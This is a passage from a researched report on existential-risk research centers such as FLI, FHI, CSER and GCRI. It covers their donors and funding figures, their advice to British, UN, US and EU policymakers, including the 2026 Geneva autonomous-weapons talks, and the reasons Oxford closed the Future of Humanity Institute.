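| 2023 | $0.6 million | — | $1.8 million |
| 2024 | $21.3 million | $17.4 million | $6.4 million |
| 2025 | $45.4 million | $46.2 million | $5.7 million |

The jump after 2023 is partly due to accounting. The 2023 figure is the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) own count of its income. One person gave $600,000 of that, and Buterin's gift covered most of the remaining costs. The 2025 figure includes $45.2 million from the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes FLI's executive director. FLI's *Financial Statements* for 2025 record this money as contributions and show that one donor supplied 99% of the year's revenue. FLI's finance page describes 2025 as a year of "limited fundraising", in which "funds functioning as an endowment" covered the gap.

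The Lightcone Foundation therefore probably holds what remains of Buterin's gift, though neither document states this. All other contributions to FLI in 2025 came to $36,821, less than one employee's salary, though FLI says it seeks to diversify its funding and has received more than 1,800 donations since it began.

In 2025, FLI spent $26.7 million on grants to other charities, $5.8 million on marketing and communications, $5.0 million on its own payroll, and $4.4 million on legal and professional services. If FLI had kept the whole $500 million gift and invested it at a 5% return, it would earn $25 million a year, a little over half of what it spent in 2025. At that rate of spending, FLI would be using up the gift itself as well as the returns.

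Buterin has since criticized how FLI uses the money. In March 2026 he said that FLI had presented a broad plan for reducing existential risks but had moved toward cultural and political action. He worried about the geopolitical effects of centralized AI policies and large-scale lobbying, and thought that politically enforced biosafety restrictions could lead to a ban on open-source AI. He prefers to fund defensive technologies that anyone can use, such as secure computer hardware and pandemic detection systems.

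He can't do much about it. By FLI's account, he is its "largest donor by far" but has no formal or informal part in its decisions. His complaint supports that account, since a donor with real influence would have less reason to complain in public. The five directors now decide how to spend the money without having to persuade an outside donor every year that they are right. In 2025, FLI paid members of this board $333,185 in consulting fees and $470,826 through the payroll.

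### Jaan Tallinn, FTX and Coefficient Giving

Jaan Tallinn has had a closer connection with the centers than any other large donor. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and FLI, and has been a director of FLI since it started. FLI says that he has donated to it and that he votes under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other four directors.

Tallinn also gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where evaluators recommend grants. The fund had given FLI $500,000 by 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*, and nearly as much to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI).

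The fund's grants grew from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, according to a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*. Even so, in some rounds the evaluators could not make all the grants they wanted to.

The three men in that title were early investors in the AI company Anthropic. Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose Future Fund began giving money to longtermist projects in 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November, ending the fund. The damage to individual centers is hard to trace. FHI was under a fundraising freeze while the fund operated, so it could not easily benefit, and FLI already had Buterin's gift. Smaller groups probably suffered more, because they had to compete for the remaining donors' money with everyone who had counted on FTX.

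Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna are the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It gave the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) £2,395,000 through Oxford University and a charity, the Effective Ventures Foundation, following earlier support in February 2023 (Open Philanthropy). By August 2025 GPI and the Future of Humanity Institute had both closed, so Coefficient Giving no longer had an Oxford center of this kind to fund.

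The next table gives the most recent income figure for each center. A dash marks a gap.

| Center | Income | Largest known donor | Donor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | About £4.2 million in total, 2005 to 2016, without research grants | Oxford Martin School, later Open Philanthropy | 60% to 2016, then — |
| GCRI | About $350,000 (2022 budget) | Gordon Irlam | About 57% |
| CSER | — | — | — |
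| FLI | $45.4 million (2025) | Lightcone Foundation | 99% |
| LCFI | —, including about £1 million a year from its founding grant | Leverhulme Trust | — |
| GPI | — | Open Philanthropy | — |

FLI's income in 2025 was about 130 times GCRI's budget in 2022. Both got more than half of their money from one source, but FLI's is a related foundation and GCRI's was an individual donor who could stop giving.

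### Whether donors steer the research

Donors can influence research by attaching conditions to their money, choosing which subjects to support, or making researchers afraid to criticize them. The evidence for each is different.

Conventional funders attached the most explicit conditions. The EU paid for work on human enhancement, Amlin for work on insurance, and the Leverhulme Trust for a center on AI. Musk set how much FLI had to pay out each year but let a panel choose the projects. The largest gifts from technology donors, Open Philanthropy's to FHI and Buterin's to FLI, were unrestricted.

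A donor who picks recipients that already share its priorities doesn't need to attach conditions. Sandberg writes that FHI was free to expand because its money came from a foundation "aligned with FHI's mission". Suppose five researchers want to study AI and five want to study volcanoes, and a donor who worries mostly about AI funds four of the first group and one of the second. Now 80% of the funded research is about AI, although nobody has changed their mind or followed an order.

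FHI was already hiring AI safety researchers before *Superintelligence* raised its income, which suggests that donors reinforced its interest in AI rather than creating it. GCRI is a clearer case of donors choosing the subject, since it published only on AI in 2021, while Irlam was paying for its AI projects.

Silence is the hardest of the three to study, because a researcher who decides not to write something leaves no record. Cremer and Kemp reported that colleagues feared for their funding, while GPI's researchers published strong objections to longtermism with Open Philanthropy's support. But criticizing a company in which the donor holds shares might cost the donor money, unlike arguing about the value of future lives.

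Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025, according to Forbes reporting summarized in Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Forbes later estimated the stake at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic. At the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, the stake would be worth up to $7.7 billion. A 10% fall in Anthropic's value would then cost the nonprofit up to $770 million, about 17 times what FLI spent in 2025.

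The writer Kevin Bass made the accusation about METR, which evaluates AI models, not about the centers. Protos did not check whether it was true. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in the foundation and bring him "no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares did not literally go to his organization. These replies answer the charge of personal enrichment, but some conflict of interest remains, since the foundation has less to give away if its shares lose value.

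Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. In the LessWrong discussion, he agreed that it is an open question whether the safety work he supported has made up for the AI development he helped finance.

In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit led by Dan Hendrycks, organized a statement calling Anthropic unsafe just before the company's stock market debut (Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*). At least 80 prominent people signed it, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). The signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* include Max Tegmark, FLI's chair, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

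Tegmark, FLI's chair, also urged investors to think twice about buying the shares. Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, sits on FLI's board, but his investment evidently did not keep Tegmark quiet. FLI was in an unusually strong position, however, because it has an endowment and refuses money from governments and from AI companies, including Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI. Its published rule names companies but does not mention individuals who own shares in them.

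An organization that needs a new grant from Coefficient Giving or the Survival and Flourishing Fund every year or two would have more reason to hesitate before signing. A missing signature doesn't show that it hesitated, because people also decline to sign statements they disagree with, and many were probably never asked.

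## Advice to governments and international bodies, 2014 to 2026

Governments can do far more about global risks than any donor, so researchers at the centers also tried to advise them. Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) spoke at the Vienna conference on nuclear weapons in December 2014, and Bostrom went to the United Nations in October 2015. Sandberg recalls that the Oxford Martin School, which paid for much of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), expected its institutes to explain how their research could change the world.

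Officials rarely acknowledge where they got an idea, which makes influence hard to prove. The best evidence is a government text that cites a center or repeats its wording. A researcher who signs part of an official report or testifies to a committee has access, but that doesn't show that anyone followed the advice. A policy that resembles a center's earlier proposal may have come from someone else, and one that merely came after the proposal is hardly evidence of influence.

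### *Future Proof* and British resilience policy

*Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) gave the most detailed advice to a single government, proposing 19 measures to prepare Britain for extreme risks. Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther ran the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, and were affiliates of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Mercer had been a policy adviser in the development ministry, and Dannreuther a consultant in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government. Eight other people from FHI, CSER and OpenAI contributed.

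The Centre for Long-Term Resilience published "Future Proof" in June 2021 because it expected public interest in preventing disasters to fade after COVID-19. Britain's National Risk Register had estimated that a new infectious disease other than influenza might kill up to 100 people. The government's pandemic plan assumed influenza and did not provide for a lockdown.

The ten priced measures would have cost about £53 million a year, plus a one-off £3 million. Almost two-thirds of the yearly cost was for free computing power for researchers. COVID-19 cost Britain over £300 billion in 2020, so these measures would have paid for themselves if they lowered the yearly chance of another loss that size by about 1 in 5,600. This argument does not depend on any claim about future generations, but it leaves out the nine measures without a price, such as more funding for AI safety research.

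The table compares some of the main proposals with what the government did later.

| Proposal in 2021 | Later policy | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|
| A prize for software that identifies unknown pathogens from genetic data | Public health surveillance that uses the same technique | Almost identical wording in a 2025 foreword |
| A Biosecurity Leadership Council | A Biological Security Leadership Council, later renamed | Almost the same name |
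| One body responsible for all biological threats | A lead minister and a Cabinet Office unit | Similar idea, which a parliamentary committee had raised in 2020 |
| Screening of all DNA orders for dangerous pathogens | Voluntary guidance | Similar idea, weaker rule |
| A Chief Risk Officer and an independent institute | A Head of Resilience | Some resemblance, but without the independent checks |
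| A better national risk assessment | A longer time horizon and more scenarios | Weak, because a review had already begun |

#### A sentence in a minister's foreword

In metagenomic sequencing, the technique in the first row, a laboratory reads the DNA of every organism in a patient's sample and compares it with known pathogens. Ord and colleagues put the cost at about £100 per sample. Used on the first COVID-19 patients, the technique would have shown a virus that resembled SARS but was clearly new. They wrote that it could detect "new, unexpected pathogens" when only "the first few patients" had caught them, instead of months afterward.

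Both phrases appear together, without a citation, in the minister's foreword to the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025). The match is too close to be a coincidence, and an official may have copied the sentence from *Future Proof* or from a later briefing that reused it. The copying shows only that someone found the sentence useful. The government might well have invested in the technology without it, since Britain was already strong in genetic sequencing. According to the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), health officials had tested metagenomic surveillance over a winter and were expanding it by July 2026.

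The leadership council is a less certain case. In 2023 the UK Government promised a "Biological Security Leadership Council". Ord and colleagues had suggested Britain's existing Synthetic Biology Leadership Council as a model, but officials could have taken the name from it themselves. The purpose also changed. Ord and colleagues wanted to connect biologists with the security services through a liaison officer. The promised council became the Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel, whose job includes finding "pro-innovation approaches to risk management".

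The panel recommended the guidance on screening DNA orders. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus, but a customer refused by one company can try another that does not check. Voluntary guidance is therefore much weaker than a rule that every company must follow. As of 2025, the government had left open the option of making the guidance law.

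The £1.83 billion that the government announced for a "Network of National Biosecurity Centres" may owe little to *Future Proof*, which recommended a National Centre for Biosecurity. Ord and colleagues had in mind something like a think tank costing about £1 million a year, while the government is investing in three sites, including the defense laboratory at Porton Down. Parliament's national security committee had also called for a national biosecurity center six months before *Future Proof* appeared.

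CLTR clearly had access to the officials who worked on these policies. Cassidy Nelson, who had contributed to *Future Proof* while at FHI, later became CLTR's head of biosecurity policy. She welcomed the 2023 strategy in *Dowden*, the UK Government press release that announced it. The government also quoted her colleague Sophie Rose when the new council first met. Such quotations give the government outside approval and the think tank recognition. In *Response to the UK Government’s refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)*, Rose, Nelson and colleagues wrote that they were "pleased to see many important commitments". Three of the six authors worked at CSER.

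#### Who checks the people in charge of a risk

Apart from computing, the most expensive proposal was about how the government manages risk. Ord and colleagues borrowed the "three lines of defence" model from industry. Units of two to six officials would manage the extreme risks that fall to their departments. A Chief Risk Officer would check their plans, and an independent institute would audit the whole system and answer to Parliament.

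For example, a unit in the business department would prepare for a solar storm that damages the electricity grid. The Chief Risk Officer would ask whether its plan could work, and the institute would look for dangers they had both missed. Ord and colleagues thought that without such checks, urgent work would always displace preparation for rare disasters.

Ministers seemed receptive at first. In July 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience welcomed a speech in which the Cabinet Office minister Penny Mordaunt discussed extreme and existential risks. In its Resilience Framework of December 2022, the UK Government created a Head of Resilience and a Resilience Directorate. It also promised a yearly statement to Parliament and a clear owner for every risk, "including complex and catastrophic risks".

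The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Response to the UK Government’s National Resilience Framework* pointed out that the framework did not include a Chief Risk Officer or the three lines of defence. CLTR thought the Head of Resilience might fill a similar role if the post had real power to oversee departments and reported to an independent body. It also wanted the framework to give more prominence to extreme risks from AI, climate change and biology, as the Cabinet Office had originally intended. Because CLTR had good reason to claim success, the omissions it listed are good evidence that the government rejected the core of the plan.

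The national risk assessment improved. Officials began to consider several scenarios for some risks, and to assess some over five years instead of two. CLTR wanted 15 to 25 years for the worst risks, because a danger that grows slowly may not look serious within five. But the government was already reviewing the assessment when *Future Proof* appeared, and the Royal Academy of Engineering helped with that review, so CLTR and its co-authors deserve little credit for the change.

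Similar words can also be misleading. Ord and colleagues asked for regular "vulnerability assessments", meaning checks on how well the government's plans would hold up in a disaster. The UK Government now has a Risk Vulnerability Tool, but it is meant to help officials protect vulnerable people, not to test the government's plans.

People linked to the centers also advised government through Parliament. The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) came from a committee whose members included Martin Rees, a co-founder of CSER, and Des Browne, a former defense secretary and visiting researcher there. Both had endorsed *Future Proof*. In the *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers agreed with the "spirit" of the committee's findings. James Ginns, CLTR's head of risk management policy, later gave evidence on the Resilience Framework to another parliamentary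 inquiry. Agreement among these groups is weaker support for their recommendations than it would normally be, because some of the same people were involved.

#### The proposals on AI

Ord and colleagues also proposed that the British government monitor progress in AI, recruit more technical experts and keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons. By 2025 the government had a permanent team that evaluates whether advanced AI could help people misuse chemistry or biology. This resembles the monitoring proposal, but by then ChatGPT had given every government a reason to pay attention to AI. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States stated that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This commitment is weaker than the one Ord and colleagues wanted, because an AI system could still analyze the warning on which a human bases the decision.

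They also asked the Treasury to change how it values the future. At its standard discount rate of 3.5% a year, £1 billion of damage 30 years from now counts as only about £356 million today. They wanted to set to zero the part of that rate that reflects only a preference for having benefits sooner. Greaves and MacAskill make the same objection to discounting.

### Toby Ord and the United Nations

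Ord also advised international bodies in person, including the World Health Organization, the World Bank and the office of the UN Secretary-General. The UN Development Programme's 2020 *Human Development Report* included a piece on existential risks under his name. Its inclusion is direct evidence that the report's editors wanted his views, but not that the UN adopted them.

A year later, Secretary-General António Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, his plan for reforming international cooperation. He called for more work to identify extreme, catastrophic and existential risks, and proposed a regular UN report on global risks and an envoy for future generations. These ideas are close to Ord's, and Ord had access to Guterres's office, so he probably had some influence. But many other people also advised Guterres, and the pandemic had given him reason to think about disasters.

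The link to the Pact for the Future, which UN member states adopted in September 2024, is weaker. The pact's opening warns of rising catastrophic and existential risks, and governments attached a declaration on future generations. But diplomats from many countries negotiated the text, and small island states had long called climate change an existential threat without relying on Oxford's definition. The pact isn't legally binding. *Future Proof* had asked Britain to seek a treaty on risks to the future of humanity, backed by Security Council resolutions, and the UN has agreed nothing of that kind.

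### Laws in the United States and the European Union

In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the yearly defense bill. The act required the Department of Homeland Security to assess global catastrophic and existential risks and to plan how to protect the public if such a disaster occurred. The research organization RAND produced the assessment, which came out in 2024 and covered AI, asteroids and comets, severe climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and super-eruptions.

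The law's title and list of hazards closely match the centers' subject, and by 2022 the centers had been using the term "global catastrophic risk" for well over a decade. The act defines existential risk more narrowly than Bostrom does, as human extinction only, so a permanent world dictatorship would not count. The shared vocabulary suggests that the field's ideas had reached Congress, but it doesn't show that any particular center was the source. GCRI's co-founder Tony Barrett joined the Department of Homeland Security in late 2024, too late to have affected the law.

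The Future of Life Institute (FLI) played a more visible role in Europe. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, regulated AI by its use, so software that ranked job applicants would face strict rules. A general-purpose model can rank applicants, write poems and answer medical questions, so it was unclear which rules would apply to its developer. FLI argued that the developer should have duties of its own, because a small company that builds a product on someone else's model can't inspect or repair that model.

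The final law of 2024 places such duties on developers of general-purpose models and stricter ones on developers of the most powerful models. FLI was asking for such duties before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and governments had already begun to discuss general-purpose systems. The release therefore didn't raise the issue, although it is probably much of the reason the final rules were so extensive. FLI contributed to the debate, but nobody can say whether the law would have been different without it.

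### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva conference of 2026

FLI's campaign against autonomous weapons dates from an open letter in 2015. In 2017 FLI released *Slaughterbots*, a short film made with Stuart Russell in which swarms of tiny drones hunt people down. Campaigners showed it to diplomats in Geneva. FLI wanted a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others.

The talks took place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member countries and works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. On 29 October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly supported negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to Fakti's *UN begins debate on “killer robots”*. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. The majority could not override these opponents in the Geneva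 talks.

Before the conference, seven countries had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027. The Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer then suggested 15 days in each of the next two years, with a draft treaty by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). His plan added five days in total but would finish a year later. Some governments found even this too ambitious. As the conference opened, Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the United States would probably oppose talks on a binding treaty.

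The conference ended early on 21 November. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the countries agreed to "develop" an instrument over two years, as reported in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A group of experts will recommend whether the instrument should be binding. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. That is fewer than had voted for the resolution in New York.

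Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and thought a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and warned that armies were already using the technology. More than ten years of talks have led to a process for writing rules, but no rules have been adopted.

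It is unclear how much credit FLI can claim even for this. Its letter and film brought publicity and the support of AI researchers, whose views on technical questions diplomats had reason to consider. But Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch, the Red Cross and many governments wanted the same outcome, and Guterres had asked for a treaty by the end of 2026.

Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons could achieve little if governments defined them badly. *Future Proof* cites the British Ministry of Defence's description of an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". A drone that finds and kills anyone in a certain uniform doesn't need to understand anyone's intentions, so a ban based on that definition would not cover it. Ord and colleagues noted that no system then in development would have met the definition.

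### Unelected advisers

Unelected advisers wrote *Future Proof*, and Open Philanthropy was FHI's largest donor when the report came out. Critics of the field object that a few wealthy people can influence public policy by funding the experts whom ministers consult. Cremer and Kemp's complaint about the field's unusual moral views applies here too. *Future Proof* also called for a new institute on extreme risks and more money for AI safety, biosecurity and forecasting, which would have meant jobs and grants for people like its authors.

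Its defenders can answer that ministers make the decisions and in this case rejected the most ambitious proposals. Companies and professional associations also lobby governments, often in private, whereas anyone can read *Future Proof* and dispute its arguments. Officials also needed outside help, as the estimate of 100 deaths shows. Public funding would have made the research less dependent on private donors.

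This answer is convincing for advice that people can trace. It is less convincing for the sentence in the minister's foreword, because readers could not know that it came from a think tank's report, so they had no reason to ask who had funded the report. Governments could largely solve this by citing their sources. The objection is weak on autonomous weapons, since FLI was on the side of 163 governments, and the few that opposed them were powerful enough to stop a treaty without donors' help.

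## Why Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, 2020 to 2024

In 2020, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which hosted the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. When *Future Proof* appeared in June 2021, FHI was advising governments on extreme risks but still could not recruit freely. It closed less than three years later, with a large part of its biggest grant unspent.

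FHI's former staff have described these years in detail, but Oxford has released only a few sentences, so nearly all the evidence comes from one side of the dispute.

### From 40 staff to none

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Chris Timpson becomes chair of the faculty; Open Philanthropy gives FHI £13.3 million |
| Late 2019 | FHI is at its largest, with around 40 staff |
| Late 2020 | The freeze on hiring and fundraising begins |
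| 2021 | FHI's AI governance team leaves Oxford; the rest of FHI moves to new offices |
| 2022 | FHI loses the ability to update its website |
| November 2022 | The cryptocurrency exchange FTX goes bankrupt |
| January 2023 | An offensive email that Bostrom wrote in 1996 becomes public |
| August 2023 | Bostrom returns from suspension after Oxford's investigation |
| Late 2023 | The faculty decides not to renew the remaining contracts |
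| 16 April 2024 | FHI closes |

Several former staff told Ough that relations with the faculty worsened after Timpson took over. Timpson declined to comment. FHI also received its largest grant that year and started a two-year program for young researchers. The faculty suddenly had many more posts and payments to process, which might have increased friction under any chair.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) attributed the hiring freeze to the faculty in its closing statement, while Ough (2025) attributes it to the university. FHI sometimes negotiated exceptions to it. Staff may have expected the freeze. In a chapter on FHI in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Ough quotes a former member who remembered a shared document from 2019 in which colleagues listed the risks to FHI's survival. Many named some form of "administrative headwinds", including "the hiring freeze". Either an earlier freeze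 already existed, staff expected one, or he misremembered the year.

FHI relied on hiring replacements because its contracts were short and Bostrom extended only about 30% of them, so a hiring freeze was especially damaging. At that rate, a staff of 40 on contracts averaging two and a half years would shrink to 12 after two and a half years without new hires, even if nobody left before their contract ended.

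FHI's decline had several causes. Tanya Singh, who had run much of its administration, described it as "death by a thousand paper cuts". The AI governance team, FHI's largest, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions, according to Sandberg. By June 2022 the number of staff had fallen back to its 2017 level. Singh, who sometimes worked 22 hours a day, left that month, and the faculty sent a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. FHI's seminars became less frequent.

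Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker, who told him he would have to return his computer. Bostrom was in the Alps working on a book. He later told Ough that the closure was a relief.

### How a faculty can block an institute that has money

After a donor approved a grant and Oxford accepted it, the faculty still had to make the money available in FHI's account. To employ a researcher with it, FHI then needed the faculty to approve a post and issue a contract on university pay. A delay at any of these steps could stop a project, however much money FHI had.

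Sandberg illustrates this with a small grant that the donor and the university had already approved. Before FHI could use it, an administrator had to read and write 308 emails, which would take almost 26 hours at five minutes each. FHI's staff jokingly called this amount of work "one Oxford". This is a single case, told by people who were angry about it. The emails aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether FHI's own mistakes caused some of the delay.

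The £13.3 million grant, which came from what was then the largest donation in the faculty's history, shows the same problem on a larger scale. Sandberg says so much of it remained unspent because the faculty had limited capacity to handle hiring and later imposed the freeze. The first reason suggests that FHI's income had outgrown the faculty's administration before relations broke down completely. If each researcher cost £80,000 a year, the grant could have paid for about 33 more people for five years, almost doubling FHI's staff. A faculty that normally fills a few posts a year would have needed extra administrators to hire that many. FHI could presumably have paid for them, but neither side has explained why that didn't happen.

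FHI also had trouble hiring the kinds of people it wanted. Sandberg says it could hardly ever appoint senior researchers whose discipline belonged to another faculty. He also thinks the university's preference for conventional academic careers worked against people from under-represented groups and practically blocked FHI from hiring some of them. Bostrom thought the faculty was used to appointing someone to teach ancient philosophy and replacing them 40 years later. FHI needed more flexibility because it kept changing its subjects.

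The restrictions could also affect outside work. During the first wave of COVID-19, Jan Kulveit of FHI led a forecasting project that he wanted to extend to medium-range forecasts for the whole world. A donor offered the money, but the university found it too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit wanted to hire software engineers from outside, and the expansion never happened. Nobody knows whether governments would have acted on the forecasts, but the case shows why FHI's staff thought these delays could lead to deaths.

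The faculty had ordinary reasons for some of its rules. An employer may be held responsible for an accident on a work trip, and FHI's staff sometimes traveled without completing risk assessments. They also used Gmail instead of the university's email system. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept paying the monthly charges. These problems were minor, but faculty staff had to deal with each one, which left them less time for FHI's grants and contracts.

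### What FHI's staff got wrong

Sandberg blames the faculty for FHI's "gradual suffocation", but he also admits three failures by FHI. The first is that it "did not invest enough in university politics". He thinks an organization inside a larger one has to make sure that both benefit, and that both know it. Niel Bowerman, FHI's former assistant director, told Ough that FHI valued ideas that might improve the world, while the faculty valued papers in prestigious philosophy journals. So FHI could do well by its own standards without giving the faculty much it wanted.

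Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed much of FHI's relationship with the university from 2011, puts more of the blame on FHI. Ough quotes him saying that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When Ó hÉigeartaigh arrived, FHI's staff regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting him monthly and found that FHI could do nearly everything it wanted if it followed the right procedure or told the right person beforehand. The administrator later worked on a public holiday to help a researcher's wife with a visa problem. This experience is the best evidence that better management could have helped, but FHI was much smaller then, and Ó hÉigeartaigh expects that later disputes were too entrenched for the same approach to work.

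Sandberg also admits that FHI several times made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford, because its staff misjudged how people would take their messages. He gives no examples, but one may be FHI's request that Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, ask the vice-chancellor to give FHI more autonomy. FHI's staff told Ough that this was not well received. The faculty could easily have thought that FHI was using a donor to bypass them.

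The third failure was keeping an informal structure for too long. Four researchers can decide over lunch who will talk to the faculty, but 40 people in several teams need someone with the time and authority to do it. Bostrom disliked interruptions and often worked at night. Singh, who was sometimes his executive assistant, said she knocked on his door only seven or eight times in five years. This protected his writing, but it must have made him hard to reach about decisions he hadn't delegated.

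Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the program for young researchers, made a similar criticism when he resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom that he shared with staff and some allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put his own research before FHI's relationship with the university. Someone else passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom thought it was well meant but said it "set us back administratively by about a year".

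Sandberg advises anyone starting a similar institute to seek long-term funding with few restrictions on topic, which he considers more valuable than a large amount. FHI's history supports him, since it ended with a large sum it couldn't spend. He also recommends administrators who understand the research, and a flexible structure, which he distinguishes from little structure.

He still defends short contracts because he believes that dismissing a permanent employee at Oxford is almost impossible. He doesn't discuss how they make it harder to recruit experienced professors, who might have had more influence in the faculty when FHI needed support. A professor with a permanent post is unlikely to give it up for two years at an institute with an uncertain future.

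### Attempts to save the institute

FHI's senior staff considered several options. Bostrom could have kept control of research and handed management to a chief executive. FHI could have joined one of Oxford's colleges, or left the university, as its AI governance team had done. It also discussed moving to the Faculty of Physics.

None of these plans succeeded. Staff blamed Oxford for many of their problems but were reluctant to leave because they valued the connection with the university. Ough reports that some suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the move to Physics. Bostrom later told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when new rules and procedures were making work harder. Closing or leaving then would have freed about 40 people to continue elsewhere, but by 2023 most had already gone.

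### Oxford's explanation

Oxford gave the press two statements. In Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a university spokesperson called the closure a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers for their contribution. The other, in the Oxford Times, referred to a regular review of "the best structures for conducting our academic research". Neither explained what was wrong with FHI's structure. Ough later sent the university a detailed list of questions and received the second statement again in reply.

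Bostrom says the university gave him a more specific reason, which was that it didn't have the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. He asked whether the 1996 email had played any part, and the university said it had not. Ough notes that Oxford has not contradicted this account.

A shortage of administrative capacity would fit much of what FHI's staff say. Both sides would then agree that the faculty couldn't administer an institute of this size, and would disagree mainly about whose fault that was. A shortage also fits the dates, because FHI's research had been unusual since it joined the faculty in 2005, but by 2020 it had far more money and staff, and many more researchers from outside philosophy.

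This explains the freeze better than the closure. FHI was much smaller by late 2023 than in 2019, so it should have taken less work to run. The faculty may have decided that years of conflict had made even a small FHI too much trouble, but Oxford hasn't said so.

### Other explanations

#### Bostrom's email

In 1996, when he was 23, Bostrom joined a discussion about offensive communication styles on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group interested in using technology to overcome human limits. As an example of blunt speech, he wrote that Black people were "more stupid than whites" and that he thought this was true. He wrote that he did not dislike Black people, and used a racial slur to describe how others would interpret the sentence. By his account, he apologized within 24 hours.

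Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist who had become a critic of the movement, found the email many years later. When Bostrom learned that it was about to become public, he released it himself with a new apology, which Sandberg posted on Twitter on 9 January 2023. He wrote that he completely repudiated the "disgusting email". He also wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and healthcare sometimes leads to differences in cognitive ability, and that whether genes contribute to differences between groups was outside his expertise.

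Many readers found this apology inadequate because they had expected him to reject the claim about race and intelligence, and he had left part of the question open. Some academics considered his answer on whether he supported eugenics, "No, not as the term is commonly understood", evasive. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words", according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*, a repost of a *Guardian* report.

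Oxford suspended Bostrom during its investigation and forbade him to contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI. In August 2023, a representative of the university told him, "We do not consider you to be a racist," and accepted his apology as sincere.

The email became public more than two years after the freeze began, so it can't have caused the freeze. A contributor to an earlier review of FHI's position at Oxford wrote in an online discussion, *FHI has shut down yesterday*, that the relationship was already "highly dysfunctional" before the controversy.

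The email may still have affected the final decision, which came only a few months after Bostrom's return. FHI had fewer allies by then, and closing it would have been easier to defend. Because of the suspension, FHI also lost months in which it might have negotiated a solution. Staff told Ough that the university refused to discuss FHI's future with them because this was a matter for the director, whom it had suspended.

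#### The collapse of FTX

FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the best-known supporters of effective altruism, and the company's collapse damaged the movement's reputation. In the summer of 2022, many people from FHI's building, including FHI's staff, traveled to the Bahamas, where he and his colleagues were planning large gifts to longtermist projects. FTX went bankrupt about two years after the freeze began, so its collapse too can only have influenced what came later. The bankruptcy also removed a possible source of money for running FHI independently, although there is no evidence that Bankman-Fried had agreed to pay for that.

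#### Hostility to longtermism

Members of the faculty could have disliked longtermism well before 2020, so the dates don't rule out hostility to it as a motive. Torres, quoted by Cherwell, called longtermism a "noxious ideology" and described FHI's work as "eugenics on steroids". A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism told Ough that the university had "a weird beef" with effective altruism, apparently because of personal grudges. But neither account shows why the faculty acted, because Torres did not speak for the faculty and the former employee belonged to the effective altruism movement.

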